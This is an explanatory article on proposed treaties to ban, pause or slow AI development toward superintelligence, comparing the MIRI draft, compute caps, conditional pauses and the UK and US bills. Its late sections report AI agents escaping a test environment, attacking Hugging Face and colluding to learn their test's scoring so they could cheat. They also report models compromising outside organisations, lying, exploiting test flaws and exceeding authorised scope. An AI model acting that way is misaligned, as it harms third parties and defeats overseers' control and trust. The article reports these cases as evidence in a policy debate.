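# Treaties to halt or slow AI development toward AGI and superintelligence: the reasons and the costs

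## What is being proposed, and where the debate stands

A treaty to halt or slow AI development would bind states to stop or restrain work on artificial intelligence that matches or surpasses humans at all cognitive work. No such treaty exists, but researchers and campaign groups have written drafts. In 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States put forward bills that would ban the most powerful systems at home and commit their governments to seek a ban abroad. Supporters fear that people could lose control of such systems, with consequences as severe as human extinction. Opponents doubt that states could enforce a ban, and point to the medicine, science and wealth that the technology might bring.

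### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across all cognitive domains. Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or superintelligence) is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend.

A prohibition is a legal ban on developing a class of AI systems, with or without a condition for lifting it. A pause is a halt meant to be temporary. A slowdown is continued development at a deliberately reduced pace. Company leaders who favour a slowdown tend to call it "pacing".

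*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligence in the United States. Its official summary defines superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition includes AGI, since a system only has to match humans, and not on every task. Read literally, the ban might cover some models already on sale. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

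The British bill, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), defines superintelligence differently, as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible. This definition makes no comparison with human minds. A system that proved theorems better than any mathematician but could not harm the state would be legal, while a fairly narrow system for cyberattack might not be.

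President Donald Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration calls AI in general "super intelligence" (SI). So American officials quoted in the news about managing SI usually do not mean machines smarter than everyone.

### How developers build frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, are built using chips, data and algorithms. A developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first phase of training, the network predicts the next token (a fragment of a word) in a text, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely. This is repeated over trillions of tokens. The developer then trains the model on tasks that can be scored, such as writing a program that passes its tests, so that it learns to complete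 tasks as well as continue text.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this takes. For the first phase engineers use a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter per token to produce the prediction and four to work out the correction. Training a network of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

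Treaty drafters like this number because it depends on chips, which are physical objects. A large training run occupies many thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months, in buildings that use conspicuously large amounts of electricity, and very few firms can make the processors. States already control the trade in them. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. The Commerce Department had just tightened the rules again, this time also for overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power.

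Algorithms are much harder to police because they are ideas, which spread through papers and the people who know them. Algorithmic progress means improvements that let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. If methods became twice as efficient every year, a capability that takes 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ FLOP in three years, and a treaty limit fixed between those two figures would no longer cover it.

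### From relinquishment to prohibition, 2000–2025

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, made an early version of the demand in *Wired* in April 2000. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" dealt with robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He worried that their products could copy themselves, and that small groups could make them without the rare materials or large installations that a nuclear weapon requires. He proposed that people give up certain lines of research altogether, which he called relinquishment. He thought verification would be difficult but not hopeless, and cited the experience with biological weapons.

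The demand became specific in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly, but the laboratories carried on.

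In October 2025 the same institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until stated conditions of safety and public support are met. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* lists among the statement's signatories Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The 2023 letter would have stopped every model above a certain power for six months, whereas the statement applies only to superintelligence and sets no time limit.

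### The events of 2026

On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former minister, asked the British government in the House of Lords what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In his essay *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, written soon afterwards, Hunt pointed to the arms agreements of the late Cold War and the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence that hostile states can reach difficult agreements. He also recalled that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said at Davos that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit, but Hunt saw no sign that they would.

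Over the summer, the campaign gained incidents it could point to. In July a group of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Mondaq, Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations after a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the models with internet access. Also in July, employees of AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

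Most of the political activity took place in September. On the 3rd, Sanders announced he would seek a permanent ban on superintelligence, the first prominent American politician to do so, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On the 8th, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons. ControlAI, the non-profit that Miotti runs, had drafted it. It is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

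A day later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10 per cent, and that his company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned with a similar warning. Within three days of Coxon's warning, more than 70 members of both Houses had urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to adopt the ban. In letters described in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the former Cabinet Office minister Darren Jones also asked for a multinational treaty, but his was for the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", which Sobel wants to ban.

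On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and safeguards could catch up. Two competitors quickly agreed, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026). Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company had been discussing the same thing.

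The United Nations General Assembly opened the following week, and *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) gives the sequence of events. On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 states in declaring that human beings must keep control of AI. On 22 September, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, none of which is a limit on development.

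The Sanders–Casar bill appeared that same day, Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. In addition to the permanent ban, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set rules for reviewing models. Individuals who evade either measure would face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also make it US policy to pursue international agreements and export controls against superintelligence anywhere. In a speech on 2 December, Sanders said he would revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

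In late September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, set up a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Then on 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promise internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary.

### The American, Chinese and British positions

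Trump put the American position most bluntly at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," he said, and added that the United States would let nothing "control or stifle SI" (*Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, The Daily Jagran, 2026). He acknowledged that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful managing. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead, and that talks with Beijing can reduce shared dangers in the meantime.

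Xi publicly emphasizes access to AI. He promotes open-source AI, offers help to developing countries and has warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". On safety, the state news agency Xinhua reported that he told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). That goal would still allow superintelligence to be built, as long as somebody controlled it.

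The dialogue between the United States and China is correspondingly modest. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side the official texts from September, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council uses "AI". Both mention exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November or earlier. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said the coming leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release. The meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account in AsiaOne, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major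 military operation should start without a human being. This restricts how armed forces may use AI but does not limit how capable the systems may become. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

When Sobel presented his bill, Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that British ministers would not support it but were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Three days later, the Cabinet Office rejected a proposal for an emergency power to shut down AI models. It said that blocking models in the UK "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere" (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026). Advocates of a treaty could use the same argument. Sobel's bill was due for a second reading on 13 November, but its prospects were poor without government backing.

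Burnham sounded more alarmed by the end of November. He told a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and he called for international agreement on four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* calls the intended result a "Manchester Compact". The summit due to adopt it is on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Sobel also wants AI safety on the G20 agenda. None of the four guardrails is a prohibition, and at the current pace AI could change a lot in the year before the summit.

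As of early December 2026, no government has publicly backed a binding ban on superintelligence. Support comes from individual legislators, campaigners and scientists. The closest joint step by states is the 22-country declaration, which affirms human control as a principle.

### Prohibit, pause or slow down

Miotti and Sobel want to prohibit superintelligence and let other AI development continue, including for defence and economic competition. The proposal is attractive because most of the industry could keep working, but it depends on recognising superintelligence before it exists. For that reason, the British bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors" to superintelligence.

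A pause on all frontier development avoids some of that difficulty because it stops the next model even if nobody can say how close to superintelligence that model would be. It also stops much development that nobody considers a threat to humanity. Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for both a pause and a ban, and the Sanders–Casar bill also includes both. The bill's pause ends once an American regulator is operating, which is a much lower bar than solving alignment.

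Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in the second part of his essay, published on 30 November and summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He proposes independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks.

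Miotti replies that slowing down on the way to superintelligence does nothing about the danger of reaching it. That objection is fair if alignment needs decades of work or is impossible, but a slowdown might be enough if alignment needs another two or three years. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long alignment will take. The two sides are closest on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI with less and less human involvement. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to halt it outright, while Amodei wants to limit its speed.

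## What the draft treaties would forbid and allow

The most complete draft treaty for a worldwide halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles that would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades, while allowing people to keep using existing models. Other proposals are less restrictive. One would cap training compute without restricting research, another would stop a model only if auditors found its risks unacceptable, and ControlAI's would ban only superintelligence.

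### The MIRI draft

Article I would bar member states from developing superintelligence or letting anyone in their territory do so. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that members would not have to enforce the ban on states outside the treaty, but they would have to help with, or at least not obstruct, "reasonable measures" against such states. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a system for that, so the draft also treats anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence.

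The main limits apply to training compute. A training run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and use only methods on an approved list. The run could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved it in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, even for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

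Models that exist when the treaty takes effect get a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many have published weights (the trained parameter values), so no government could stop people from running them. The lower limit is meant to prevent people from substantially improving them.

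Inspectors can only enforce a limit on training if they know where the chips are. The draft would require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or on one fast network to keep them at a declared, monitored site. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed this threshold by accident. Companies would still own their chips, and states would have 120 days to locate and register them all.

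Scher and colleagues set the cluster limit at 16 chips because of how long a cluster of that size would take to reach the training limits. With today's methods and good utilisation, it would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴. A hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore train a medium-sized model without permission, but a banned run would be very slow. Sites with 100,000 chips are easy to spot from their size and power use, and sites with 10,000 probably are too. The drafters are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and below 100 they expect detection to be quite difficult. They admit the 16-chip limit would be hard to enforce and say it might have to come down to eight.

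At the declared sites, inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a data centre restricted to slow cables could still run existing models, but large-scale training would be impractical. Inspectors would also rely on cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

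Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory. This is more realistic than for most goods because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make them. Members could buy AI chips from one another fairly freely, but sales to outsiders would normally be refused, which gives states a reason to join. Taiwan would need a special arrangement. The drafters suggest that it accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

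Article VIII would restrict research that materially advances progress toward superintelligence or weakens verification. The restrictions would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across scattered sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. A research controls division would classify this research as either controlled or prohibited, and states would have to monitor the controlled research. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

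### Who decides, and who enforces

An executive council would govern the treaty and make decisions by consensus. Its only initial members would be the United States and China. A technical body led by a director-general would do the daily work. In an emergency, the director-general could tighten a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The consensus rule would make the treaty easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, but it would also weaken challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected secret site at 24 hours' notice. These inspections need the council's consensus, so the two countries with the most chips could each block one on their own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence services as well, and the draft protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum.

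A companion version avoids this problem. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, proposes a 15-seat council that could order an inspection by majority vote. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected states. But the United States and China would then have to accept being outvoted on matters they regard as vital to their security, so the treaty might lose its two most important members.

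Under the MIRI draft, enforcement would start with trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If these fail or there is no time for them, Article XII permits "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on a project, seizure of its chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. A single member could act on credible evidence without prior approval from the treaty's council, even against a state that never signed. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the action afterwards, but its consensus rule appears to let the United States or China block a finding against itself.

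Scher and colleagues point to precedents in the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, including the Stuxnet cyberattack, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed, and the air strikes of June 2025. They argue that stating the threat openly makes deterrence clearer and lets the treaty limit the use of force. A state that left the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and other states could still attack any superintelligence project it later started.

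### How low the ceiling is

Many models already in use were trained with more compute than the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵, or twenty times the ceiling. The treaty would let people keep running all three models but would forbid developers from repeating the training runs that produced them.

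The treaty would probably allow new models about as capable as the original GPT-4, but nothing close to the best systems of 2026. Training methods have improved since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. If they became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much as a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, which is slightly more than GPT-4 used.

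The drafters set the compute limit low on purpose. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and they think guessing too high would do far more harm than guessing too low. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but no one can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. As a precedent for a ceiling below the existing level, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

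### Why the draft restricts research as well as chips

How long a fixed compute ceiling holds depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after n years a run of C FLOP achieves what this much compute achieves today:

C × gⁿ

Scher and colleagues use an estimate from Ho and colleagues (2024) that training becomes three times as efficient each year. After five years, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would do about what 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP does today (3⁵ = 243), which is about twelve times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. A developer could do this without moving any chip from its declared location or exceeding the ceiling.

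The research group Epoch AI later estimated a rate of about sixfold. At that rate, since 6⁵ = 7,776, the same legal run would match about 7.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 400 times the GPT-4 estimate. The treaty's basic approach would stay the same, but a ceiling on compute alone could work for a much shorter time.

The technical body could lower the ceiling to keep pace, but compliance would soon become hard to inspect. The ceiling would have to fall to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years at threefold annual progress, and in about two and a half years at sixfold. The drafters calculate that 16 unmonitored chips can perform that much computation in a week. After five years of sixfold progress, a single H100 could do the equivalent of today's banned run in about a day and a half. Governments would then have to watch individual machines. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers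 would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor them or that it would be right to try.

These figures assume that new methods help small runs as much as large ones, and that progress continues at the same speed under a treaty. Both assumptions may be too strong. Researchers test ideas by training models, so a ban on large runs would probably slow algorithmic progress even if research stayed legal. At a rate of 1.5 times a year, the five-year gain would be less than eightfold, and a run at the ceiling would still fall short of GPT-4's compute in today's terms. Reviewing the threshold periodically might be enough at that rate, but it would not be enough for long at three or six times a year. The case for restricting research therefore depends heavily on how much the limits on chips would slow progress.

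Average rates also hide sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that one invention, the transformer (the neural-network design behind most language models), cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Another jump of this size could make the ceiling unsafe before the technical body noticed. Scher and colleagues also worry that some approach other than today's neural networks might succeed with far less compute, in which case controlling chips would offer little protection.

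Research could also continue through existing models, because the draft lets people run them and a sufficiently capable model could do AI research itself. In August 2025 the drafters thought that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much, but developers have released considerably stronger models since then. If a treaty let people keep using models that could improve algorithms, inspectors would have to check what each model was working on, which the drafters concede is much harder than checking whether a new one is in training. The draft was written for the models of 2025 and would need tighter rules on use if states adopted it now.

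### Can anyone define research toward superintelligence?

Article VIII uses words such as "materially", "significantly" and "dramatically" without giving figures for them. Suppose a team finds a way to train a medical model with half the usual data. The work has a specific application, but the same method might make general models cheaper to train. The team could not tell from the text whether its discovery was legal.

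In practice a committee would decide what counts as research toward superintelligence, and it could forbid too little or too much. Companies and governments would press it to allow valuable work, and it might approve real advances while appearing strict. A very cautious committee might stop large areas of harmless computer science.

A sharper rule might require researchers to name a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact, and forbid tasks as broad as predicting text. But that rule would have allowed the transformer, which Google's researchers presented in 2017 as a method for machine translation. A ban on any method that also worked well in other fields would have covered the transformer, but only after someone had tried it elsewhere, when the paper was already public.

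Scher and colleagues reply that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but that if states want to prevent superintelligence, they have to stop the research that leads to it, because better algorithms can substitute for more compute. They leave the exact boundary of the restricted research to the research controls division, which would answer researchers' questions and revise the categories as the field changed. The model is American nuclear secrecy under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made broad categories of information secret by default and let an agency decide what to release. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have good answers about the article's details.

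They also point out that relatively few people work close to the boundary. By their estimate, the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building frontier models. A vague rule is easier to follow if the people it most affects can ask for a ruling before starting a project. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and any of them could have a useful idea. The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a bomb requires fissile material, which is hard to make, while a better training algorithm can be a few lines of code.

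The version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a clearer rule. It restricts any improvement to the methods used for frontier models that raises capability or efficiency, as well as all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. Officials could apply this rule more consistently, but it would restrict far more work that poses no danger. The November draft permits more research, but its boundary is vaguer. Neither text gives researchers a rule that is both narrow and predictable, and the research restrictions are the least finished part of the proposal.

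### A compute cap without a research ban

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP two years earlier. Above 10²¹ FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed safety rules, such as security requirements and outside audits. The treaty would also ban AGI and superintelligence, however much compute they used.

This treaty is stricter than MIRI's in one respect, because it prohibits possessing and using systems above the ceiling as well as developing them. Read literally, it would have required OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4. It is much looser on research, because it doesn't restrict work on algorithms, even though Miotti expected them to improve. Instead, member states would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, members would have to cut the ceiling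 to a third of its level every year, and would eventually face the same problem of small, hidden clusters.

The definition of FLOP also has a gap. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, but developers now do most training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster and less precise, so a company could argue that little of its training run counted. Scher and colleagues closed this gap by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher.

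### A pause only when auditors find unacceptable risk

Treaty proposals differ on how much compute should trigger oversight. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews existing proposals and finds thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The paper's own proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, gives no figure and would let AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, set and revise the threshold.

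Above the threshold, the treaty would allow training runs of any size as long as developers passed inspection. The institutes would examine a model at intervals during training, with some access to its internal workings, while accredited auditors checked the company's security and management. Governments would have to pause the model's development if an institute found an unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control.

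This would sacrifice much less than a general halt if most models turned out to be safe, and it builds on tests that companies and institutes already carry out. But the tests cannot yet support the judgement it requires. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A model that fails to show a dangerous skill may have been tested badly, and one that can answer questions about biology may still be of no help in making a weapon. The developer must convince the institutes that the risk is acceptable, but the treaty does not specify how much risk is acceptable or what happens when two institutes disagree.

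MIRI's drafters oppose waiting for such a warning because, they argue, no reliable method can predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, and once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as any further training. The two drafts therefore disagree mainly about testing. A conditional pause keeps most of the safety with far fewer drawbacks if auditors can recognise danger during training, but if they usually recognise it too late, only a limit set in advance will help.

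### A ban on superintelligence alone

ControlAI's proposal, which the British bill puts into legal form, has the narrowest target. In June 2026, ControlAI's founder wrote in Persuasion that the United States should prohibit superintelligence at home and seek an international agreement against it.

The essay in Persuasion also warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could, within a few years, make the resources needed for superintelligence too small to monitor. MIRI would restrict research for the same reason. A ban on the finished system doesn't address this problem unless governments also act against earlier steps, which is presumably why the British bill covers "precursors". Regulators may act too late if they read that word narrowly, but if they read it broadly enough to include better training methods, the ban starts to resemble MIRI's and has the same problem of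 definition.

| Proposal | Bans | Permits | Leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Superintelligence; training above 10²⁴ FLOP; more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites; prohibited research | Existing models; supervised training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP; smaller runs without approval; research on specific applications | The boundary of restricted research; many verification details |
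| Miotti | AGI and superintelligence; development, possession and use of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP | Regulated systems from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP; algorithmic research | How to recognise AGI; the powers of the future enforcement agency |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Further development of a model whose risk an institute finds unacceptable | Training of any size that passes the audits | The compute threshold; "unacceptable" risk; disputes between institutes |
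| ControlAI | Superintelligence | Other AI development, subject to limits on precursors | How to recognise superintelligence in advance; how far "precursors" extends |

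## The argument from catastrophic risk

A treaty like MIRI's would end most frontier research and permit strikes on data centres. Its drafters justify such measures with an argument about catastrophic risk, which has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers may build superintelligence soon.
2. Nobody yet knows how to align it.
3. If alignment failed, humanity might never recover.
4. Nobody can tell in advance at what point in development the danger begins.
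5. Societies do not tolerate a comparable risk from any other technology.
6. States should therefore stop development now, and keep it stopped until the risk is low.

Someone could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion, because a treaty might fail to stop development or might do more harm than it prevents.

### Near-certain disaster or a one-in-ten chance

Supporters disagree about how likely disaster is. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would wipe out humanity. They say training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour, so developers will get systems whose goals only loosely match the intended ones. Evolution similarly selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception. A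 superintelligence would pursue its goals at humanity's expense, because people use resources and could build a rival. Nobody would survive, so the developers could not learn from their mistake.

The MIRI draft relies on a much weaker claim, that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act. Scher and colleagues leave open whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

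Critics of the stronger claim point out that it needs several steps to hold at once. If there were five independent steps, each 90 per cent likely, the chance of disaster would be only 59 per cent (0.9⁵). But survival may also require that somebody solves alignment, that every leading developer applies the solution, and that competition leaves enough time for both. Multiplying probabilities doesn't settle the dispute, because the result depends on which outcome one treats as the default.

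The difference matters for policy because, if disaster is nearly certain, the benefits of building superintelligence now hardly count, as nobody would live to enjoy them. If the chance is 10 per cent, policymakers have to weigh them against the risk. Bloomberg, in a piece reprinted in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, says that nobody knows how likely disaster is and that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the odds are still worryingly high. It describes the book by Yudkowsky and Soares as the most extreme form of the warning.

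### Could superintelligence come soon?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the year by which respondents gave this a 50 per cent chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024.

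These dates depend heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098, 56 years later, although the two questions seem to describe nearly the same event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports an even larger gap in the 2023 survey, more than 69 years. The surveys show that many researchers think superhuman AI is possible within decades and that their estimates have moved closer, but they are a poor guide to the year.

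Superintelligence could arrive much sooner if AI took over AI research. Many prominent people now take this possibility seriously. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). But the 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about the timing of such a feedback loop and about whether it is possible at all. A Cybernews survey from October 2026 also found little agreement about AGI, though it had only 103 respondents. Of these, 52 per cent thought that AGI still needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 22 per cent thought it already exists (Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*).

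The argument holds if there is a real chance that superintelligence will arrive before anyone can align it, whenever that might be. Bengio adds in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that laws and treaties take years or even decades to put in place, so states should prepare even if AGI is far away. This is a good reason to negotiate now but a weaker reason to halt now, because if superintelligence is forty years off, an early halt gives up a lot of useful AI for little extra safety.

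### Can anyone align it?

This premise has the best support. Training sets a model's parameters automatically, so engineers don't write its goals, and nobody can read those goals from the parameters or change the goals by hand. Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that developers have so far failed to solve. Users can still trick frontier models into giving answers that developers tried to block, and models sometimes lie or exploit flaws in their tests. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence.

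Bengio explains why instructions alone may not be enough. Suppose developers give an AI a goal and a safety rule, both written in ordinary language. There is no problem if the AI can easily achieve the goal while obeying the rule. But if the two conflict, the AI will search for interpretations of the rule that permit the goal, as a tax lawyer searches the tax code for loopholes. A more capable AI would find more loopholes, and nobody has written a version of the rule that has none.

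Developers reply that AI could help them solve alignment. Scher and colleagues doubt this, though they concede it might work if companies were far more cautious than they are today. An early AGI may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and a stronger one is more dangerous to build. Either way, researchers would have to trust the system's work or find a way to get useful work from it without trusting it. No one has tested this with a system of the relevant strength, so both sides are relying on forecasts.

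### The incidents of 2026 as evidence

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a vivid example of what can go wrong. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how their test was scored so that they could cheat. OpenAI's technical report from August dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

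Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. It also reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

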